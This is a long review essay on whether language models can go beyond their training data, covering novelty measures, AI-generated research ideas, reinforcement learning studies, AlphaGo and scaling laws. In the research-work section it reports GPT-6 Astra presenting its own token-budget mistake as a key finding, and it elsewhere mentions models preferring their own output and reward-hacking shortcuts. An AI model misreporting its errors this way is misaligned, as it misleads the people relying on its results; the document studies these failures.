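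Nobody has reliably established how varied people's answers to the same requests would be, so the similarity scores cannot show whether models are less varied than the people they learned from. For example, the river is an ancient metaphor for time, and a faithful imitator of human writing would use it often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small experiment with paid volunteers but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

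### Unusual wording and new ideas

Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that a measure of variety can rise when a prompt changes mostly the wording of a model's answers and adds few new ideas. They told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery. One embedding measure, which roughly counts the independent ways in which a model's answers differ, rose from 17.4 to 28.9. The effective number of different ideas, as labelled by a language model, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The most common idea did fall from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labeller could classify.

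The main measures in these studies differ in what they can detect:

| Measure | What a high score shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Little overlap in words | Varied phrasing | One idea written in many ways |
| Distance between embeddings | Varied wording, style and, to some extent, content | Whether the ideas differ |
| Number of labelled ideas | Different ideas among the answers | Whether they are all clichés |
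| Absence from the training set | Outputs that the model did not copy | Whether they have any value |
| Experts' ratings of novelty | Ideas that seem new to specialists | Earlier work that they don't know |
| Results after someone carries out the idea | Whether it works | Whether it is new |

Word overlap, embedding distance and idea counts compare a model's answers with one another, so they measure variety rather than originality. Ten different clichés would score well on all three. Nagarajan and colleagues could check for originality because they had built the training set. For a model trained on much of the web, researchers usually rely on expert judgement instead.

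### Research ideas before and after testing

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si and two colleagues at Stanford University compared research ideas from people and a model. They recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write ideas and to review ideas without knowing their source. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human experts' ideas but slightly less feasible.

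The AI ideas came from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent searched the literature, generated 4,000 initial ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Human experts were therefore competing with the ideas that a model had ranked highest out of thousands of attempts.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out some of the ideas, 19 from humans and 24 from AI. Ideas were assigned at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote short papers. Without knowing where the ideas had come from, 58 reviewers wrote 181 reviews. The scores below are out of 10.

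| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up slightly behind, but with only 43 ideas, that difference could be due to chance. The study is good evidence that the model's early advantage was illusory, but only weak evidence that its ideas were worse than people's.

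The drop is probably because reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work, whereas reviewers of a paper can see the results. Such guesses can greatly favor ideas that sound original and effective. Poor execution is a less likely explanation, since reviewers rated the papers in both groups as equally faithful to the original ideas and the code as equally good, though the people working on AI ideas spent about 19 fewer hours on average. Ratings before the work also poorly predicted ratings afterwards, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was negative. Expert novelty ratings alone are therefore a weak test of creative reasoning.

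### Research work in late 2026

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, but newer ones have related weaknesses. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

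That preference is a serious problem for any system that generates many ideas and keeps the best. If the model also judges the ideas, extra samples may only give it more of its own typical work to approve. But Epoch's staff graded the models by Epoch's own standards, some of which concern things like house style. Reusing an existing idea may also be sensible in a routine project.

Poor judgement can lead a model to make a claim that is new but false. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round of the test, in which GPT-6 Astra mistakenly gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

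In two other evaluations, agents were asked to do longer research projects. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two such runs, in which the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. Their own reviews of their work found many of the problems that expert reviewers later raised, but this did not lead them to a better idea. They added caveats and continued in the same direction.

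Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that people had recently invented and the models had never seen. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The best agent achieved 15% of the human technique's performance gain, although the agents had used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. This is a harder test of originality than a novelty rating because it measures whether the idea works, but so far it covers only one invention.

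### Recombining ideas and going beyond them

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning organisation fast.ai, thinks language models are good at recombining remembered material and bad at moving outside it. This would explain why a model can write a competent program from familiar parts but struggle with a research question that nobody has framed before.

It is hard to say where recombination ends. Most human inventions also combine existing ideas, and several groups often make the same discovery at about the same time because the last missing piece has just become available. If recombination includes every abstract combination of known ideas, it covers nearly all research. But if we decide that a task requires more than recombination only after a model has failed at it, we can't use the distinction to predict which tasks models will fail at.

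The technique in Owen and Bye's test joined self-distillation and policy optimisation, both established methods, so it could count as recombination, which Howard's distinction says models should be good at. The agents still came nowhere near the human result. A researcher who knows the existing methods still has to work out which of thousands of possible combinations is worth trying and how to make a promising one work. A fair test of Howard's claim would therefore have to specify in advance which ideas a model knows and which ones the solution needs, and include difficult recombinations as well as problems that require something new.

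## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning that pretraining lacks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards seems the training stage most likely to take a model beyond its pretraining text, because it rewards correct attempts however unusual they are. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether it does. In some experiments it mainly made models more reliable at problems they could already solve with enough tries, but in others the trained models solved problems that the starting model had failed hundreds of times.

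### One training step

Many of these experiments use a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, say eight, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The software then calculates how much better each attempt did than the group as a whole:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of the eight attempts are correct, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Leaving aside some limits on the size of each change, the software adjusts the parameters to increase

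Σᵢ Aᵢ · log π(yᵢ | x)

where π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model writes attempt yᵢ when given problem x. The correct attempts become more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

An attempt the model never writes has no term in this sum, so training cannot reinforce it. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every A is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts will have at least one success in only about 15% of its groups of eight.

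Reinforcement learning can indirectly make a solution more likely even if the model hasn't written it. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so rewarding a success on an easy problem may make a similar method more likely on a hard one. Much of the disagreement is about how far these effects extend.

The failed attempts are useful too. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, work out what GRPO does to any particular habit, such as a faulty step that some attempts contain. If n of the G attempts succeed, and the habit appears in k⁺ successes and k⁻ failures, the push towards it is proportional to

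k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

Suppose the faulty step appears in one of the two correct attempts, where it happens to do no harm, and in five of the six wrong ones. It is then in 50% of the successes and 83% of the failures, so reinforcement learning discourages it. Fine-tuning the model only on its successful attempts would teach it to copy the faulty step.

### Reliability on one attempt and reach over many

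If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers average this over all the problems in a test. Suppose a test has two problems, which a base model solves with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02. After reinforcement learning, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
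| 1 | 0.26 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The trained model is nearly twice as good as the base model when each gets one attempt. But it can no longer solve the second problem, however many times it tries, and the base model overtakes it at the fourth attempt.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this crossover in real models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the largest base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1%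 to 42.5% on a single attempt, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes. The base model solved 25 GSM8K problems in less than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one attempt used sound reasoning. The pattern was the same in programming, where a bad program is unlikely to pass every test by luck. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's did not close the gap between the trained and base models, nor did any of the six reinforcement learning algorithms tested.

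A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every k. Imitation therefore expanded what the model could do, while reinforcement learning did not. This counts against the simplest version of the argument from imitation. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that imitation alone could have produced the ability.

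The paper by Yue and colleagues was a runner-up for the best-paper award at NeurIPS. The paper's conclusion concerns the methods of early 2025 and does not settle whether much longer training would change the result.

### Longer training and the invisible leash

NVIDIA developed ProRL to train models with reinforcement learning for longer. The method penalises the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, which helps keep its attempts varied, and periodically updates the copy so that training can continue. Its developers presented the results as evidence that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems that the starting model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

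Four of those developers also worked on *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which measured the losses. The study recorded which questions each model could solve, because an unchanged average can hide gains and losses that cancel out. It allowed up to 16,384 attempts per question on some tasks. The second version of ProRL's 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed 175 that the starting model solved. Both models solved another 2,388.

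Some questions that a model solves only once in thousands of attempts will count as gains or losses by chance. But if the two models were equally capable, chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so 175 losses against 48 gains is good evidence of a net loss.

The results varied a lot between tasks. On one graph-colouring task, ProRL's model answered 96% of questions correctly on its first attempt and the starting model only 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, ProRL's model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. On a task about counting animals' legs, it solved 28% of questions on one attempt, compared with the starting model's 4%, but after 1,024 attempts it had solved 30% and the starting model 40%. So ProRL added some abilities, but usually fewer than it removed. The net losses were much smaller in larger models. One with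 14 billion parameters gained the ability to solve 8 questions and lost the ability to solve 23, out of more than 2,400 it could solve.

Similar results were still appearing in late 2026. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. These changes are weak evidence for the paper's general conclusion that such training "does not expand" what a model can do.

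### Problems that the starting model could not solve

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for problems on which the starting model had no measurable success. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which the player builds factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for building the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either in pretraining. In a typical puzzle, the model has to build a factory that accepts only tapes containing a certain sequence of colours.

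Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO did not improve the model because every attempt failed. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that an attempt passed. This helped at first, but after about 100 steps the model stopped improving and still almost never passed all of a puzzle's tests. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 more steps, then suddenly improved until it solved all the puzzles.

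The starting model had no successes in 12,800 attempts, which suggests that its average success rate was below about 0.03%, though not necessarily zero. I think a model that goes from there to solving the whole set has gained an ability in any useful sense of the word. However, it needed a verifier that could detect a partly working solution, because one that only accepts or rejects a final answer would have given it nothing to learn from.

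*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes another way to train on problems that the model never solves. A teacher gives a little guidance on a few of them, and once some attempts succeed, reinforcement learning can take over. This method improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary training, though the teacher presumably supplied some of the new reasoning.

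Abdulsalam and colleagues controlled the pretraining data as well, so they could examine more closely how a new method develops. They trained a small transformer from scratch on an invented grammar whose rules replace a group of letters with a single letter. For instance, *ae* becomes *c*, and *bc* becomes *a*. In pretraining, the model saw only single replacements and their reversals.

During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to one letter within 256 tokens. The harder strings were too long to finish one replacement at a time, so the model needed shortcuts, such as replacing *bae* directly with *a*, which combines the two rules above. Before training, the model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could solve problems at both of the hardest levels within 16 attempts.

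The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so the model could also earn it with an invalid shortcut. The researchers checked every step against the grammar and found that GRPO increasingly favoured valid shortcuts. A copy of the model fine-tuned only on its own successes improved faster at first but kept taking many invalid shortcuts. The calculation about faulty steps would predict this.

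Reinforcement learning produced the shortcuts, but they appeared reliably only when the pretraining data had contained many runs of several replacements in a row. The same proportion of replacements scattered among other operations did not have the same effect.

The result held in a larger model, Qwen3-4B, which learned to simplify logic circuits. On four sets of 40 problems that were too long to solve one step at a time, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. The trained model also applied one shortcut correctly in seven of nine circuits, although neither its examples nor its reinforcement learning had required that shortcut.

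The token limit matters in both experiments because, with more tokens, the starting models might have solved many of the same problems one step at a time. They lacked a short method. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare the shortcuts to lemmas, which let mathematicians reuse a long derivation without repeating it. Finding a good lemma can be a real discovery, but these experiments don't show that reinforcement learning can supply a basic operation that pretraining left out.

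### Learning to combine skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model to apply separate functions to strings, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combining them. The model learned to combine functions it had never seen together and to handle longer chains than it saw during reinforcement learning. The skill also transferred to a different task where the model knew the individual operations but had never practised combining them. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

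Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a less encouraging result with Qwen2.5-1.5B. They first fine-tuned the model on worked examples of an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic, in which symbols such as e7 stand for numbers. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to solve problems in three to five parts, but only if the examples had included some problems in two parts. Otherwise, the model did not improve on the longer problems, although it had the skills for each part.

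The same researchers also show how much a model can gain without learning a new method. Half of their problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, which is easiest to solve forwards. The other half gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to solve backwards. The worked examples used one method or both and had two to five operations. The table shows accuracy on problems with six to nine operations.

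| Methods in the worked examples | Before reinforcement learning | After practice on 2–5 operations | After practice on 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both methods had been choosing between them at random, and reinforcement learning quickly taught it which one to use. No model invented the method it lacked, but practice on harder problems improved the methods they already had. The model that worked only backwards went from 38.9% to 96.0% on the longer problems that suited it.

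Findings on whether reinforcement learning helps models combine skills conflict partly because the models practised different things. In *OMEGA*, Sun and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did little to help models combine skills they had practised separately. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

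*Composition-RL* (2026) joins ordinary mathematics problems in pairs, so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. After training on these pairs, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 69.4% of chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after training on single problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy was 78.4% after training on pairs and 58.5% after training on single problems. Models apparently need some practice at combining skills before they can combine them in ways they haven't practised.

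Models trained with reinforcement learning can still be uneven in how well they combine skills in new ways. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic on a given set of numbers to reach a target. The models learned to use more numbers than they had practised with and to build expressions with unfamiliar structures. But they learned balanced expressions such as (8 − 5) × (3 + 1) before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable when the nesting was on the right, as in 8 − (5 − (3 − 1)).

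### Why the studies disagree

The difficulty of the problems used in reinforcement learning accounts for much of the disagreement. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) varied pretraining and reinforcement learning together. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems of 2 to 10 operations, then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths.

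On problems of familiar length, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. On longer problems, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42%. The starting model could solve some of these training problems given many attempts, so reinforcement learning had correct answers to reward. Training on problems that were much too hard did not produce the same gains. An answer counted only if every step was right, so lucky guesses cannot explain the improvement.

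The team also varied how often pretraining included a particular setting, such as problems about a school instead of a zoo. When simple examples of the setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the data, reinforcement learning did not extend the model's skills to that setting. With 1%, it did, even on problems with 20 operations. The models were very small, but the experiment reconciles the two sides quite well. Yue and colleagues had mostly tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers thoroughly, while the studies that found new abilities used unfamiliar tasks.

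Longer training can help or hurt. The Manufactoria experiment still looked like a failure 400 steps into its final phase. In the invented grammar, combined replacements didn't overtake single ones until about step 12,500. But continued training on problems the model can already solve mostly makes it repeat the same solutions.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) shows why this is so common. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256 but can make the model's attempts less varied. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

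Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from these, but giving each failure a negative reward can make the failed attempts less likely and other approaches more likely. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Even in ordinary training, the model became able to solve some problems it couldn't solve before, although it lost the ability to solve a larger number. A fall in average pass@256 therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new.

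In the largest experiment of this kind, *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters, without any human-written reasoning. The number of problems the model could solve within 1,024 attempts rose at first, then levelled off while accuracy on a single attempt kept rising. The researchers call these phases discovery and sharpening. They describe the first as unlocking "dormant pathways", so they don't think the model learned to reason from nothing.

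Guessable answers make base models look better when k, the number of attempts per problem, is very high. Every answer in AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use, is a whole number from 0 to 999. A set of 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time, and a set of 8,192 almost always would. On the 2024 competition, ProRL's starting model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts and its first trained model solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30.

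The models don't guess at random, but Wu and colleagues found that some trained models repeated the same final answers more often than their starting models did. A model whose answers vary more will reach the right one by luck more often. Yue and colleagues' check of the reasoning makes it unlikely that luck explains the whole crossover, but they could read only a few solutions.

None of these studies could compare the leading closed models of 2026 with their base models, so they are better evidence of how reinforcement learning works than of how much it has added to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

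### What AlphaGo had besides human games

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37, which was so unusual that some viewers suspected a bug. AlphaGo's policy network, which had learned from human games to predict strong players' moves, estimated the chance of a professional playing that move at about one in 10,000.

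AlphaGo chose the move because, in addition to its policy network, it had a search procedure that explored thousands of possible continuations and a second network that estimated who was winning in each. The search found that the move led to better positions than the obvious moves did. With the policy network alone, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight samples would have included the move, and nothing in the network would have marked it as good.

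AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, learned Go without any human games, starting from random moves and the rules. On each turn, search usually found a better move than the network's first choice, and training moved the network towards the search's choices. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on games by expert players. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one became the stronger player within a day of training.

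Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's main developers, argued in an October 2026 essay that language models still lack what produced move 37. According to a Chinese report on the essay, 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026), Graepel sees a chain of thought as more next-token prediction, with no independent mechanism to test the model's intuitions. AlphaGo kept an explicit record of every line of play it had considered and how promising each one looked. A language model has no comparable record of its hypotheses, its confidence in each, and the questions that remain open. Its account of its reasoning may also differ from how it reached the answer.

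The computer scientist David Duvenaud objected that all this is true of people too. Graepel agreed that people reason badly alone, but said they become good at it with pen and paper and the scientific method. Duvenaud answered that giving language models similar tools should then be enough.

I think Duvenaud's argument is stronger than Graepel's. A harness can keep the record Graepel asks for and call a separate verifier. Describing a trained chain of thought as mere prediction is also misleading, since reinforcement learning has changed which chains the model writes according to whether they work. Graepel is right that scaling up a predictor doesn't by itself provide an independent test of its ideas. He left DeepMind to start a company that will build a different kind of reasoning system, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

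Go suits reinforcement learning unusually well, which limits the analogy with language models. Its rules are exact, so a program can work out the consequences of any sequence of moves by simulation. The program can easily generate games by playing itself, and it always has an opponent of its own strength. Every game has a winner, so even random play produces a useful signal. But a model trying to prove a difficult theorem can fail a thousand times and learn nothing about which attempt was closest. A program that wrote random text would essentially never produce a proof, so language models need to start from human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games.

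### Fields without a reliable verifier

Graepel asked one critic whether language models were reliable in fields where nobody can verify the answer. The critic conceded they weren't yet, but blamed current reinforcement learning methods, not the design of the models.

GRPO can reinforce a quality that merely impresses the judge as readily as one the judge rightly values. Suppose a judge accepts four of eight proposed explanations of a historical event. Three of the four accepted explanations sound confident, but only one of the four rejected ones does. Training then reinforces confidence, whether or not the confident explanations are better.

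Verifiers in mathematics can have a milder version of this problem, because a model may reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that also rewarding correct intermediate steps reduced such exploits and improved accuracy. They could do this because they had generated the problems and knew every step of the solutions.

Developers can train a model to judge work that nobody can check step by step, such as a legal argument, but then it is hard to tell whether the work has improved. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes Scientific Thinker, a model that learned to propose follow-up research from existing papers. In the published examples, one of which starts from *The Invisible Leash*, three language models compare the ideas it produced before and after training. Their preference is weak evidence that the later ideas are better science. When researchers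 carried out ideas from an earlier AI system, its advantage in reviewers' ratings disappeared.

Experiments are more trustworthy verifiers, but they are often very slow. If the team used its default settings, the model that learned Manufactoria practised on 48 puzzles at each step, with 16 attempts at each puzzle, and made about 346,000 attempts in the 450 steps before its sudden improvement. A computer can test that many simple programs quickly, but a chemist who needed a day to test each compound would take more than 900 years to test as many.

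## What more pretraining adds by itself

Reinforcement learning needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds, or at least comes close, and pretraining supplies that model. Developers can extend pretraining by using a bigger network, more text or both. They can predict fairly accurately how much this will lower the loss, but predicting what the model will be able to do is much harder.

### Diminishing returns

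For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They summarised the results in a formula, called a scaling law, for a model's loss on text it has not seen:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. E is the loss that would remain if network size and training text were both unlimited. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

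The table starts with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Each later row multiplies both numbers by ten. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the computation grows a hundredfold from one row to the next.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
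| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.752 |

The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.12 and the next one by only 0.06. Adding parameters without adding text would reach a limit sooner. With 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large network would have a loss of 1.85.

The lower rows are far outside the range of models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, so they are more useful for showing the shape of the curve than for predicting a real model's loss. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the formula to the same data and estimated E at about 1.82, which is higher than the loss in the last row.

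### Why the floor is not human ability

E is an estimate of the entropy of the text, which no predictor can remove. Much of it comes from things no reader could know, such as a stranger's phone number or which of two synonyms a writer will pick. A corpus of phone directories would have a much higher E than a corpus of multiplication tables, regardless of how clever the people who compiled them were.

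Human readers are far from E. In 2022 they were already worse than small networks at predicting the next token, and those networks were still far from E themselves. Reaching E would require predictions that no person can make, such as the prime factors in Yudkowsky's list. Yet a network that reached E would still reproduce the mistakes of the people whose writing it learned from. The value of E therefore doesn't indicate whether a model will end up above or below human ability.

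A large gain in skill can also lower the loss only slightly, because the loss is an average over every token. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and a bigger network raises the probability of the right token there from 0.01 to 0.9. The average loss falls by only 0.00045. The first drop in the table is about 270 times as large, so it could include many such gains, or it could come entirely from slightly better guesses about punctuation and surnames.

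### Copying one player at larger scale

Games make it easier to measure how much a lower loss improves performance, because the learner can play and get a score. In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023), Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues trained networks of many sizes to copy expert players in eight Atari games and in NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels each time. The Atari experts were agents the team had trained with reinforcement learning, and the NetHack expert was AutoAscend, a program of hand-written rules. The learners saw the experts' moves but not their scores.

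As the computing budget grew, the loss fell along a smooth power law and the average score rose smoothly. Researchers could also use small runs to forecast larger ones. A NetHack network with 138 million parameters reached almost exactly the predicted loss after 40 billion moves, and two other networks scored slightly better than predicted.

In Atari games, the learners' scores levelled off at the expert's average, except in Space Invaders, where they stayed below it. The expert's level was the limit whether the expert played better than people, as it did in Breakout, or worse.

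In NetHack, the learners improved a great deal but stayed well below AutoAscend:

| Player | Average score in the same role |
|---|---|
| Best earlier agent trained only on recorded games | 4,504 |
| Best agent from Tuyls and colleagues | 7,784 |
| Another team's imitator after reinforcement learning | 10,588 |
| AutoAscend | 17,274 |

The score curve flattens well below 17,274, so more of the same training would probably not close the gap. Tuyls and colleagues think part of the reason is that AutoAscend uses information its imitators lack. It keeps track of the whole game, and the loss kept improving as the team let networks see more past steps, up to 4,096. AutoAscend also checks what the character is carrying, which earlier imitators often could not see. Language models have a similar handicap, since they read finished papers but not the notebooks, discarded drafts and conversations behind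 them.

These results support the argument from imitation quite well for a learner with one demonstrator. They are weaker evidence about web text, because a learner with a single expert can't combine knowledge from different players, and there are no independent mistakes to cancel out. The chess networks that outplayed the people they imitated had learned from many amateurs. Tuyls and colleagues would have liked to use human NetHack games, which vary far more in skill, but those recordings don't include the players' keystrokes.

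### The supply of human text

The scaling law assumes that D can keep growing. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate is adjusted for discarding poor text and repeating the rest a few times. The paper projects that developers will have used all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. For comparison, Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish their figures.

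Increasing the training text from 14 trillion tokens to 300 trillion would lower the loss by only another 0.05, according to the formula above. Scarcity matters more in narrow subjects, where there may be very little text. For example, there are a limited number of careful accounts of how someone solved a hard research problem, and most researchers never write one.

Developers therefore add synthetic data, which is text written by models. Without any selection, a network learns nothing new from text sampled from its own probabilities q, because the expected loss on that text is lowest when the network stays at q. Chance can also make the network worse. An idea with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples, and a network that trains only on those samples may lose the idea for good. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) observed this kind of loss over several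 generations of training in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In later experiments, keeping the human text in the mixture largely prevented it.

Synthetic text is useful when it contains something the network would not reliably produce by itself. A stronger model may have written it, or a verifier may have removed the wrong answers, as with AlphaProof's hundred million formal proofs. Restating known facts in several ways can help too, since a network may otherwise recall them in only one direction.

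If the next network's corpus includes millions of checked solutions, the network learns to imitate solutions that passed a verifier as well as human writing. It may still be true that no later stage adds a signal of quality to a base model, but this may no longer matter, because the pretraining text already contains one. The old constants also stop applying, since E depends on the kind of text. A lower loss on a corpus full of synthetic solutions may only mean that the corpus is easier to predict.

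### Sutskever's doubts about scale

Ilya Sutskever, who helped make scaling the dominant approach while at OpenAI, was sceptical of it by November 2025. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a conversation with Patel, he called the supply of pretraining data "very clearly finite" and said that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out".

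Sutskever thinks the deeper problem is that models generalise far worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, but he thinks models are more like the first. He suspects that developers make this worse by designing reinforcement learning tasks to resemble the tests they want models to do well on.

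Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day would take in about 160 million by age 15. A pretraining corpus of 14 trillion tokens is tens of thousands of times larger. One possible explanation for the difference is that evolution prepared people to learn from less data. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for. He concludes that people have a better way of learning as well as a better starting point.

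The best argument against him is that a model can learn slowly and still be worth training, because a company pays for the training once and can then run a million copies, whereas every student has to start again. If practice is cheap and someone can build a verifier, 10,000 hours of practice may be enough. This works well for programming competitions but poorly for the many valuable kinds of work where practice is slow or nobody can define success.

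Progress since the interview has also been faster than "peter out" suggests, though Sutskever didn't say when the slowdown would come. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and credited it to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on a broad index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. These findings and the proofs of 2026 count against the prediction that current methods would soon stall, but not against his claim about scaling up pretraining, since the acceleration coincided with a shift towards reinforcement learning.

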